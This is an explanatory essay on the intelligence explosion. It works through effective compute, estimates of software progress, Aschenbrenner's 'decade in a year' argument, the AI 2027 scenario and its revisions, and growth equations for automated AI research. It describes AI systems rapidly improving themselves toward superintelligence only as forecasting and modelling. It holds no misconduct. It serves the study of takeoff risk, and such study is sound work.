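# The intelligence explosion: how much AI progress could be compressed into a short time, and whether humans would notice and respond

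## What is meant by an intelligence explosion, and how AI progress is counted

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI so fast that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The idea began as a thought experiment in the early decades of computing. It is now a practical question because AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about how much progress would happen, how quickly, and which past rate to measure it against.

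### Good's argument and its hidden step

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that an explosion "will clearly occur" once people put a good enough machine to work designing a better one.

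Good uses "unquestionably" and "clearly" where his argument needs more support. His premises show that one machine could design a better one, but not that the better machine could improve on itself by as much again, let alone in less time.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument premise by premise and named the missing one the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks an opponent's best move is to deny this thesis. Intelligence might have a ceiling, it might not correlate with design ability, or returns might diminish. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker, but intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting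 point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raise the same objection to Good in economic terms. They argue that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop depends on some input that AI cannot supply.

Good's argument can succeed without his full thesis. Chalmers notes that the thesis need only hold for one kind of system and a limited number of steps, as long as those steps lead far beyond the human level. The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single thing. Programming ability would be enough, if systems with more of it can build systems with still more, and if the abilities people care about rise with it. That last condition may well hold for only some abilities. The claim that progress gets "ever faster" needs a further premise, and Chalmers assumes that later machines run on hardware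 much faster than a brain. Even then, disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop the process. If none of them does, whether an explosion follows, which Good treated as certain, is an empirical question about how much each round of improvement contributes to the next.

### Two definitions

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI dramatically accelerating AI progress, so that years of advances happen in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use a much stricter definition, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

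Simple arithmetic shows how growth could reach infinity in finite time, as the second definition requires. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, by which point infinitely many doublings have happened. As Chalmers says, real machines would reach physical limits well before that. The second definition is useful for classifying equations, but it excludes a burst of progress that stopped after a few months, which would still matter a great deal. From here on, "intelligence explosion" has the first meaning, which does not imply growth to infinity.

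That choice leaves the definition without a sharp boundary. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) acknowledge in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that any speed threshold is fairly arbitrary. Ten years of progress in one year would clearly count as an intelligence explosion, but twelve months of progress in eleven months would not.

People often confuse an intelligence explosion with the automation of AI research or the acceleration of AI progress. Automation means that machines do the research. It can be complete without lasting acceleration, because progress can jump when machines take over and then slow as discoveries get harder. Acceleration means that the pace of progress keeps rising, and it may not require complete automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which people always keep some share of the research tasks,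 but progress can still speed up if that share shrinks quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs, and they stress that it may be temporary.

An intelligence explosion is a large amount of AI progress in a short time. Davidson and colleagues observe that it could happen without continuing acceleration. If replacing human researchers made progress ten times faster and the pace then held steady, a year's worth of advances at the earlier pace would arrive about every five weeks. Conversely, a pace that doubled once a decade would be accelerating, but too slowly to count as an explosion.

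Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops through which AI can contribute to further AI progress. In the software loop, AI systems develop better algorithms, data and training methods, which produce better AI systems on existing chips. In the chip design loop, AI systems do research that makes each chip more powerful, which leads to better AI systems. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more factories and chips, which are used to train and run AI systems that improve the robots.

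The software loop can run fastest because a company can put an improved system back to work almost immediately, while new hardware takes time to manufacture. A software intelligence explosion is one that runs on this loop alone, with a roughly fixed stock of chips.

### Effective compute and orders of magnitude

Saying that years of AI progress could fit into months requires a unit of progress. The usual unit is based on compute, the amount of computation used to build or run an AI system. Developers improve models both by using more compute and by using it more efficiently. Effective compute accounts for both by multiplying physical computation by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new training method triples efficiency, a company that trains on the same chips as last year gets a model that would have needed three times the compute with last year's methods.

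Software progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Many researchers call it algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it. Anson Ho gives an example in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but it does substantially better on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Ho calculates that this amounts to a 2x to 5x gain in efficiency each year.

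A known weakness of the measure is that it can overstate progress when developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities while using 3% of the training compute. That counts as a gain of more than thirtyfold, even though it required training the larger model first.

Because these quantities grow by multiplication, researchers count them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and five OOMs are a factor of 100,000. Multiplying growth factors is the same as adding their OOMs. Davidson and colleagues take physical training compute to have grown 4.2x a year (0.62 OOMs) and software efficiency 3x (0.48 OOMs). Together these give about 1.1 OOMs of effective compute a year, which they round to a factor of ten. As a rough link to capability, they put about three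 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and about three more between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### How fast compute and software have grown

Estimates of physical compute are fairly reliable, as long as the different quantities they measure are kept separate. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same figure for the most compute-intensive models and notes that, if the trend lasted until 2030, developers could train such models with roughly 3,000 times more compute, or 3.5 OOMs.

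The world's total stock of AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, by about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. The computing power used in the largest training runs has therefore been growing faster than the stock available for them, which cannot continue indefinitely. Newer figures on Epoch AI's front page show that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If additions keep growing at 2.5x a year, the growth rate of the whole stock will gradually fall towards that rate.

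Estimates of software progress vary far more, and three figures recur. The lowest, 3x a year, comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues and covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated about 3.5x in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues list this estimate as covering both pre-training and post-training, in which developers teach the model to reason, use tools and follow instructions. The highest, 10x, is Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay for all training combined, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

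The difference in coverage explains only some of the gap between 3x and 10x. Ho's table puts the Whitfill estimate at 3x and classes it as mostly pre-training, because companies publish so little about the compute they spend on post-training. The methods are also unreliable. As a check, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) picks a narrow band of capability, finds at least three models that reach it, and fits a line to the falling compute they needed. With so few points, the slope of the line is very uncertain. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute, which works out to an annual gain of more than 200 million times.

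The other approach fits a statistical model to capability, compute and release date, and its main weakness is its assumptions. Ho concedes that one of his papers assumed that every company's software was equally good at any given moment, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower by Whitfill's estimate.

Other figures mostly fall within the same range. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed about 4x a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training needed to match GPT-2 on text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. But GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the gains from better software seem to depend on scale. An estimate of several-fold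 progress a year looks safe, but the 10x figure is one well-informed person's judgement, based on evidence that person calls "pretty shoddy".

### Five orders of magnitude in ordinary years

These differences matter when converting OOMs into years. A year of progress is the gain that one calendar year brought at some stated past rate. Suppose that AI researchers raise software efficiency by five OOMs. That gain equals about ten and a half years of progress if software efficiency ordinarily grows 3x a year (0.48 OOMs), but five years if it ordinarily grows 10x a year (one OOM).

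The number of years also depends on which past rate of progress is used for comparison. In the past, capabilities rose because of both software and chips. At that combined rate, with training compute growing 5x a year, the same five orders of magnitude represent far fewer years of progress.

| Software progress per year | OOMs per year | Five OOMs in years of software progress | Five OOMs in years of software and compute progress |
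|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (low end of Ho's interval) | 0.30 | 16.6 | 5.0 |
| 3x (pre-training only) | 0.48 | 10.5 | 4.3 |
| 3.5x (pre-training and some post-training) | 0.54 | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| 10x (all training, best guess) | 1.00 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 50x (high end of Ho's interval) | 1.70 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

So the same technical achievement could count as a decade of progress or as three years of it, depending on the assumed annual rate. Likewise, a decade of software progress is a factor of about 59,000 at 3x a year and ten billion at 10x, so a forecast of "ten years in one" means little unless the forecaster states the rate.

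### Better models and more copies

All of these software figures concern training efficiency, which lets a company get a better model out of the same chips. Efficiency at inference, which means running a finished model, is a separate quantity, and improving it lets a company run more copies on the same chips. If a data centre can run 10,000 AI researchers and a new technique halves the computation each one needs, it can run 20,000.

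Tadepalli compares this to population growth, and argues that an explosion needs both more researchers and more capable ones. Extra copies cannot make up for ability that none of them has. Tadepalli finds it implausible, for example, that any number of first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. But if systems became more capable without ever needing less computation to run, they would have to spread a fixed amount of computation over a growing list of tasks.

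There is little evidence on how fast inference is becoming more efficient. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9x and 900x a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI, but prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Tadepalli's main source excludes hardware gains and covers only openly available models. It implies that the computation needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, has fallen about 3.2x a year. Combining this estimate with three from training lowers the figure to about 2.5x, with a range from 1.5x to 7.5x. In Tadepalli's simulations, doubt about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether a software intelligence explosion happens, more than the other five inputs combined.

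## The argument that a decade of progress could fit into one year

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known estimate of how much progress an intelligence explosion could bring in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that automated research could compress ten years of software progress, or at least five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. OpenAI had dismissed him that April, and he launched an investment fund for advanced AI alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He therefore had inside knowledge and a financial stake. Most of his numbers can be checked, though, and some are easier to check now than in 2024.

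The argument has four premises:

1. Better algorithms raise effective compute by about half an OOM a year, so ten years of such progress comes to five OOMs.
2. AI systems will become able to do the whole job of an AI researcher.
3. A leading company will have enough chips to run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers, who will soon work at ten or more times human speed.
4. A research effort roughly a million times larger will make software progress at least ten times faster, even though chips for experiments remain scarce.

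If all four premises hold, five or more orders of magnitude of progress happen within a year. Aschenbrenner defends the tenfold speed-up mostly while answering objections, but the conclusion depends heavily on it, because the other premises establish only that a company would have a great many researchers.

### One more jump, or several

Aschenbrenner illustrates the size of five OOMs with the gap between two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-4. A summary of his essays in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Situational Awareness* (2024) describes that gap as four years of progress from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's. He thinks this progress came from about five OOMs of effective compute, close to the six that Davidson and colleagues assume. An intelligence explosion would add another jump of that size, starting from systems that already match expert researchers.

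The original jump took four years rather than ten because chips were improving too. Aschenbrenner estimates that physical compute grows by another half an OOM a year, and he adds gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. His "decade" counts only software progress. In a year with five OOMs from software and the usual half from chips, effective compute would grow by 5.5 OOMs instead of one. AI progress as a whole would then be about five and a half times faster than usual, which is still enormous but well short of the tenfold speedup that "ten years in one" suggests.

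He also writes that the gains may come in one to three large steps. The final training of a leading model takes months, so a company could fit only a handful of such runs into the year. Its automated researchers would find improvements in small experiments, then apply several OOMs' worth together in one or two big runs. Alternatively, the company could use one of its five OOMs to shorten a training run to days.

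The comparison with GPT-2 and GPT-4 gives a sense of how much effective compute is involved. Nobody has seen what five more orders of magnitude would do for a system that already works at expert level, so extrapolating from models that were compared to schoolchildren is much less secure than the compute arithmetic.

### Is half an order of magnitude a year the right rate?

Half an OOM a year, a factor of about 3.2, is close to the lower estimates of software progress. Ho's best guess is a full OOM a year, and at that rate research would need to go only five times faster, rather than ten, to produce five OOMs in a year.

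A more serious problem is that gains from better software seem to depend on scale, and past gains came while training runs were growing quickly. Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains only when developers train with a lot of compute. With a fixed stock of chips, ten years of human research might therefore have produced fewer than five OOMs. Half an OOM a year is a fair, even cautious, description of the past, but a less reliable forecast for a period in which only the software improves.

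### Can AI do the whole job?

Aschenbrenner focused on AI research because it needs no laboratory or robots. Researchers read papers, think of ideas, test them on computers, interpret the results and start again. Some of the most valuable ideas have been simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output. In 2024 he thought that if existing trends continued, AI could match or surpass the best researchers by the end of 2027.

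By late 2026, AI systems do a fast-growing share of AI research and development. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people at the company can finish in hours or days.

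AI systems are strongest at tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that they can now often complete very large programming projects of this kind. Choosing which experiment should get scarce chips is harder to check, because it may take weeks to learn whether the choice was right. If recent trends continue, AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Chan and colleagues, who also think full automation within a few years should be taken seriously. Their timeline is somewhat later than Aschenbrenner's, but it hardly refutes his premise.

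### How large the automated workforce would be

Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 million researchers comes from a calculation based on tokens, the words and word fragments that language models produce. He assumed that a company in 2027 would have tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing about a dollar an hour. At 2024 prices a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from a leading model, so the chips could generate around a trillion tokens an hour. He guessed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. At that rate, the chips could match nearly 200 million people working day and night. He set aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves about 100 million.

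Chan and colleagues did a similar calculation in 2026 with better data. They estimated that OpenAI alone could generate about 10^13 tokens a day with the computing power it has for running models. To estimate how many tokens a day of research takes, they used a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models produced about 5 x 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers.

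| | Aschenbrenner, for 2027 | Chan and colleagues, for OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated per day | 24 trillion | 10 trillion |
| Tokens per eight-hour day of research | 48,000 | 500,000 |
| Days of research done per calendar day | 500 million | 20 million |

(The 500 million is larger than Aschenbrenner's own figure because each of his researchers works three eight-hour shifts a day, and because it leaves no chips for experiments.)

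Most of the difference comes from how much computation a day's work is assumed to take. Aschenbrenner's figure, a guess about human thought, is a tenth of what models used on the benchmark. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million researchers. His guess is almost exactly at the optimistic end of that range.

There are reasons to lean towards the low end. Producing the 10 trillion tokens would take all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, much of which now serves customers. If the company gave a tenth of that power to research, the central estimate would drop to 2 million. The calculation also assumes that systems with expert ability would need about as much computing power to run as today's. And a model that produces 500,000 tokens on a task has not necessarily done a good day's work.

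Even so, leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. For a company with 2,000 researchers, 20 million would be a 10,000-fold increase, and 2 million would be a 1,000-fold increase. Aschenbrenner's "million times more research effort" looks too high on these numbers, but his premise can still hold despite an error that large. It would fail if the AIs lacked the ability to do the research, because running more copies would not fix that.

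A company could also run fewer copies of a model, each at a higher speed. Aschenbrenner uses an estimate from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that one copy running k^2 times faster can replace k^3 copies. If k is 5, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125. A workforce of 100 million copies at five times human speed would become roughly a million at about 100 times human speed. Total output would fall by four-fifths, but a project could still finish sooner if each step has to wait for the one before.

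### What a tenfold speed-up requires

Aschenbrenner claims that a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times faster, and he calls that estimate conservative. Whether it is depends on how much extra researchers would speed up progress if the number of chips stayed the same.

Suppose that every doubling of the workforce raises the pace of progress by the same percentage. A 10,000-fold increase is a little over 13 doublings, so each doubling needs to raise the pace by only 19% to make progress ten times as fast. Each doubling would need to add 26% for a 1,000-fold increase and 12% for a millionfold increase. More generally, if the pace is proportional to the workforce raised to the power λ, a workforce N times larger gives a tenfold speed-up when λ = 1/log10(N).

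A tenfold speed-up from a 10,000-fold increase in research labour is a weak return. If the same rule holds at every scale, a company that lost nine-tenths of its researchers would still progress at 56% of its former pace. Chan and colleagues think progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers as today. If it would slow by more than 44%, the same rule implies that the automated workforce would deliver more than a tenfold speed-up.

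The argument may not hold. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. There may also be a part of research that extra workers cannot shorten at all. If waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of research time today, and nothing can reduce that wait, progress can never go more than ten times faster, however many researchers there are. If waiting takes up half the time, progress can at most double in speed, and adding researchers stops helping quite early.

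The argument then depends on whether automated researchers could learn ten times as much from the same chips. Aschenbrenner thinks they could, because they would have absorbed every earlier result and could spend the equivalent of months checking a single experiment before running it. Colleagues he asked at AI companies agreed that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments should cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Only the top of that range reaches the tenfold gain he needs, but he expects further gains from better intuition and from experiments that need less compute.

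The best objection Aschenbrenner has heard comes from his friend James Bradbury, who asks why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to leading models, and answers that they lack chips. Aschenbrenner replies that few of them worked on language models until recently, and that they don't know what the companies know. Both men are offering informed impressions. A tenfold speed-up seems plausible on this evidence, but calling it "conservative" is too strong. The speed-up would also have to last the whole year, even as each discovery made the next one harder to find.

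### AI 2027: the same idea with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April, turns this kind of argument into a story with specific dates, in which a fictional American company automates its own research during 2027. Its numbers come from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which replaces Aschenbrenner's single leap to automated research with four stages. For each stage, *Takeoff Forecast* estimates a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software improves with AI's help than with humans alone.

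| Stage | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier | Years humans alone would need to reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 5x | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human researcher's whole job, faster and cheaply | August 2027 | 25x | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than any human | November 2027 | 250x | 95 |
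| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000x | – |

AI takes over coding first because coding is easier to check than research judgement, and so easier to train. This stage is defined as the point when the company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 AI coders for each of its human researchers, with each coder finishing tasks 30 times faster than the company's best programmer. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that coding as a whole would go about 100 times faster. Overall progress would go only about five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Progress speeds up much more only when AI takes over those decisions as well.

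The gaps between the stages are five months, then three, then one. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's central guesses, humans working alone would need 118 years to make the same progress. That figure assumes a fixed number of people with a fixed stock of chips, for whom discoveries keep getting harder, so the later years bring less progress than a calendar year has in the past. The claim is still far bolder than Aschenbrenner's, and far less certain than the table makes it look. The 80% interval for the 95-year gap runs from 2.4 years to a million, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies on intuitive judgement. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, they gave a median date of April 2028 for superintelligence, with an interval from June 2027 to after 2100.

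### How the authors have revised it

Even when it was published, the scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but the medians for a superhuman coder in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* were 2028, 2030 and 2033, depending on the forecaster. Scott Alexander, one of the authors, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

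In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version of the model had, in large part because the authors now expected less help from AI before that point. Two months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable trends were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The blog Second Thoughts noted that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65%, while AI's contribution to research, which matters most here, was only 17% of what the authors had predicted by then.

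After that, the forecast dates moved earlier again, because coding agents had improved faster than the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, had expected. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August 2026 the group judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It also acknowledged some misses. For example, the scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen. The group's model now included the time needed to retrain a system before it can benefit from new ideas, which made the fastest explosions less likely.

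The largest change came on 10 November. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attributed a 1.7x speed-up to AI and concluded that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028, so after nineteen months of revisions the forecast is back near the scenario's original date of August 2027.

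It is unclear how much weight this last revision should carry. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the authors' model put the chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November at less than 4%. The model may have been too cautious, or the new estimate may be too high. METR itself would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3x. The five-month lead is also only in the pace of progress, since the superhuman coder, which the scenario dates to March 2027, has not arrived.

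Ramez Naam, a sceptic, compares the scenario with the length of task that AI systems can complete in real use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that the scenario's curve, at an 80% success rate, is 111 times above OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 114 times above Google's figure. Part of that gap may come from a mistake in drawing the curve, which Lifland and Kokotajlo had admitted in February. But Naam also finds that task lengths estimated from current benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times above the two companies' figures, and the mistake in the curve can't explain that. Work inside AI companies is much messier than test problems, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will do a researcher's whole job within months, though AI can speed up research a great deal before it reaches that point.

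The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters have moved in the right direction but slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". That seems reasonable, given that the evidence has already led the same forecasters to shift their dates by years in one direction and then by years back.

### The bottlenecks Aschenbrenner names

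Aschenbrenner lists five things that could slow or stop the process. He considers the shortage of chips for experiments the most important. Some research tasks may also resist automation, and physical limits may leave less than five orders of magnitude of algorithmic improvement to find. Ideas may become so much harder to find that a vast workforce only keeps progress at its present pace. Finally, diminishing returns could soon end a quick burst of progress.

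He thinks these obstacles make an overnight explosion implausible, but he still expects AI to go from automated researchers to vastly superhuman systems in about a year, or a few years at most. He also sketched a slower timetable to account for tasks that resist automation. Early automated engineers would speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, which is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. A year later, systems that automate more than 90% of research would speed up progress at least threefold, and progress would reach the tenfold pace in 2028 or 2029.

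## When the feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

A huge automated workforce could suddenly make software progress much faster. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate both outcomes with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the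 last.

Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The first three doublings then last two months, one and a half months, and a little over one month. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does, so each doubling is shorter than the last.

### The standard equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

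dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is research effort (how much work researchers are doing at a given moment), and dA/dt is how fast A rises.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once. Ten people searching a house for lost keys won't find them ten times faster than one person, because some will look in the same drawers. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its pace of research.

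The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. If β is 0, a team of fixed size doubles software quality at regular intervals, but if β is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

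In most fields, research effort grows only when somebody hires more people. After full automation, the researchers are themselves software, so effort rises in proportion to software quality. In symbols, E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting kA for E gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls and progress fades, although it never quite stops. If the two are equal, software quality keeps doubling at regular intervals.

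Researchers usually express this comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. The ratio is also the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

The weakest step in this derivation is E = kA. It holds if better software lets AI researchers run on less compute. If better software makes them more capable instead, the result depends on how much extra research a more capable system can do. Chan and colleagues assume that this extra research rises in proportion to training efficiency, but acknowledge that this is questionable.

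### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from research by humans. In a field that grows steadily, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. In a rough example published by Forethought, Eth and Davidson compare the median efficiency gain on large problems across many families of algorithms, 28% a year, with the growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, which they advise taking with an "especially large grain of salt".

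Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which covered computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in each field, and compared its growth with the growth in training efficiency. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But only the 90% interval for language models, from 1.1 to 3.2, lies entirely above 1. Two others run from 0.7 to 2.1 and from 0.4 to 2.7.

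Values of r above 1 are not unusual. Forethought cites earlier estimates from Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Davidson's own estimate for AI chips is about 5, though it may be too high. Chips did not set off an explosion by themselves, because people had to supply the growing research effort. A high r leads to acceleration only if the technology does the research that improves it.

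The main reason to distrust these estimates is that some past software gains may have depended on growing computing power, in which case r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. For example, Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in computing power may have made it easy to discover new techniques that don't work at smaller scales. With fixed chips, researchers would have to keep searching at a scale they had already explored.

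Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them, so software research on a fixed stock of chips would reach a ceiling however many researchers joined in. They also suggest that the real limit may be less strict. Companies may have found techniques suited to large training runs because they expected more chips every year. Researchers with a fixed stock would have a reason to look for techniques that make better use of small runs, as some academics already do.

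Other problems make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out post-training, and they don't fully count the value of systems that can do things earlier systems couldn't. Forethought thinks each omission could understate r by up to a factor of two. After allowing for both, Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4 under past conditions. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips, which puts the threshold well inside the range again.

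The measure of research effort could count too few people or too many. Counting only people who publish on language models leaves out those in neighbouring fields whose ideas language models use, while counting everyone in AI includes many who contribute nothing to language models. Either error distorts r if the number of people wrongly left out or included grows at a different rate from the rest.

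Tadepalli avoids some of these problems by estimating two kinds of returns instead of one. Efficiency returns measure how quickly research expands the automated workforce that a given stock of chips can support. Capability returns measure how quickly research removes the limit placed on it by tasks only humans can do. A self-sustaining software explosion requires both to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (interval 0.60 to 8.22).

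An explosion happens in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The share rises from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model covers only the computation that runs AI researchers and leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training, so 49% is probably too high as an overall estimate.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same growth equation and also stresses that good estimates for the most advanced AI are hard to get. It cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is much lower than Tadepalli's 49%, although the two questions differ.

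### Seventeen months, then six weeks

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were right. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 2^0.39 (about 1.31), and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

If the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, in line with a recent estimate for training efficiency, the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. After nine doublings, about 17 months have passed, software quality has risen by 2.7 orders of magnitude, and progress is more than ten times faster than at the start.

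If the same formula continued to hold, the next nine doublings would take only about six weeks and add another 2.7 OOMs. The nine after that would take less than four days, and infinitely many would fit into the first 19 months. These figures describe the model's behaviour and are not a forecast. The formula has no physical limits and keeps r constant, although Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1. It also allows cycles of improvement to become arbitrarily short. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) proves that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time unless they do.

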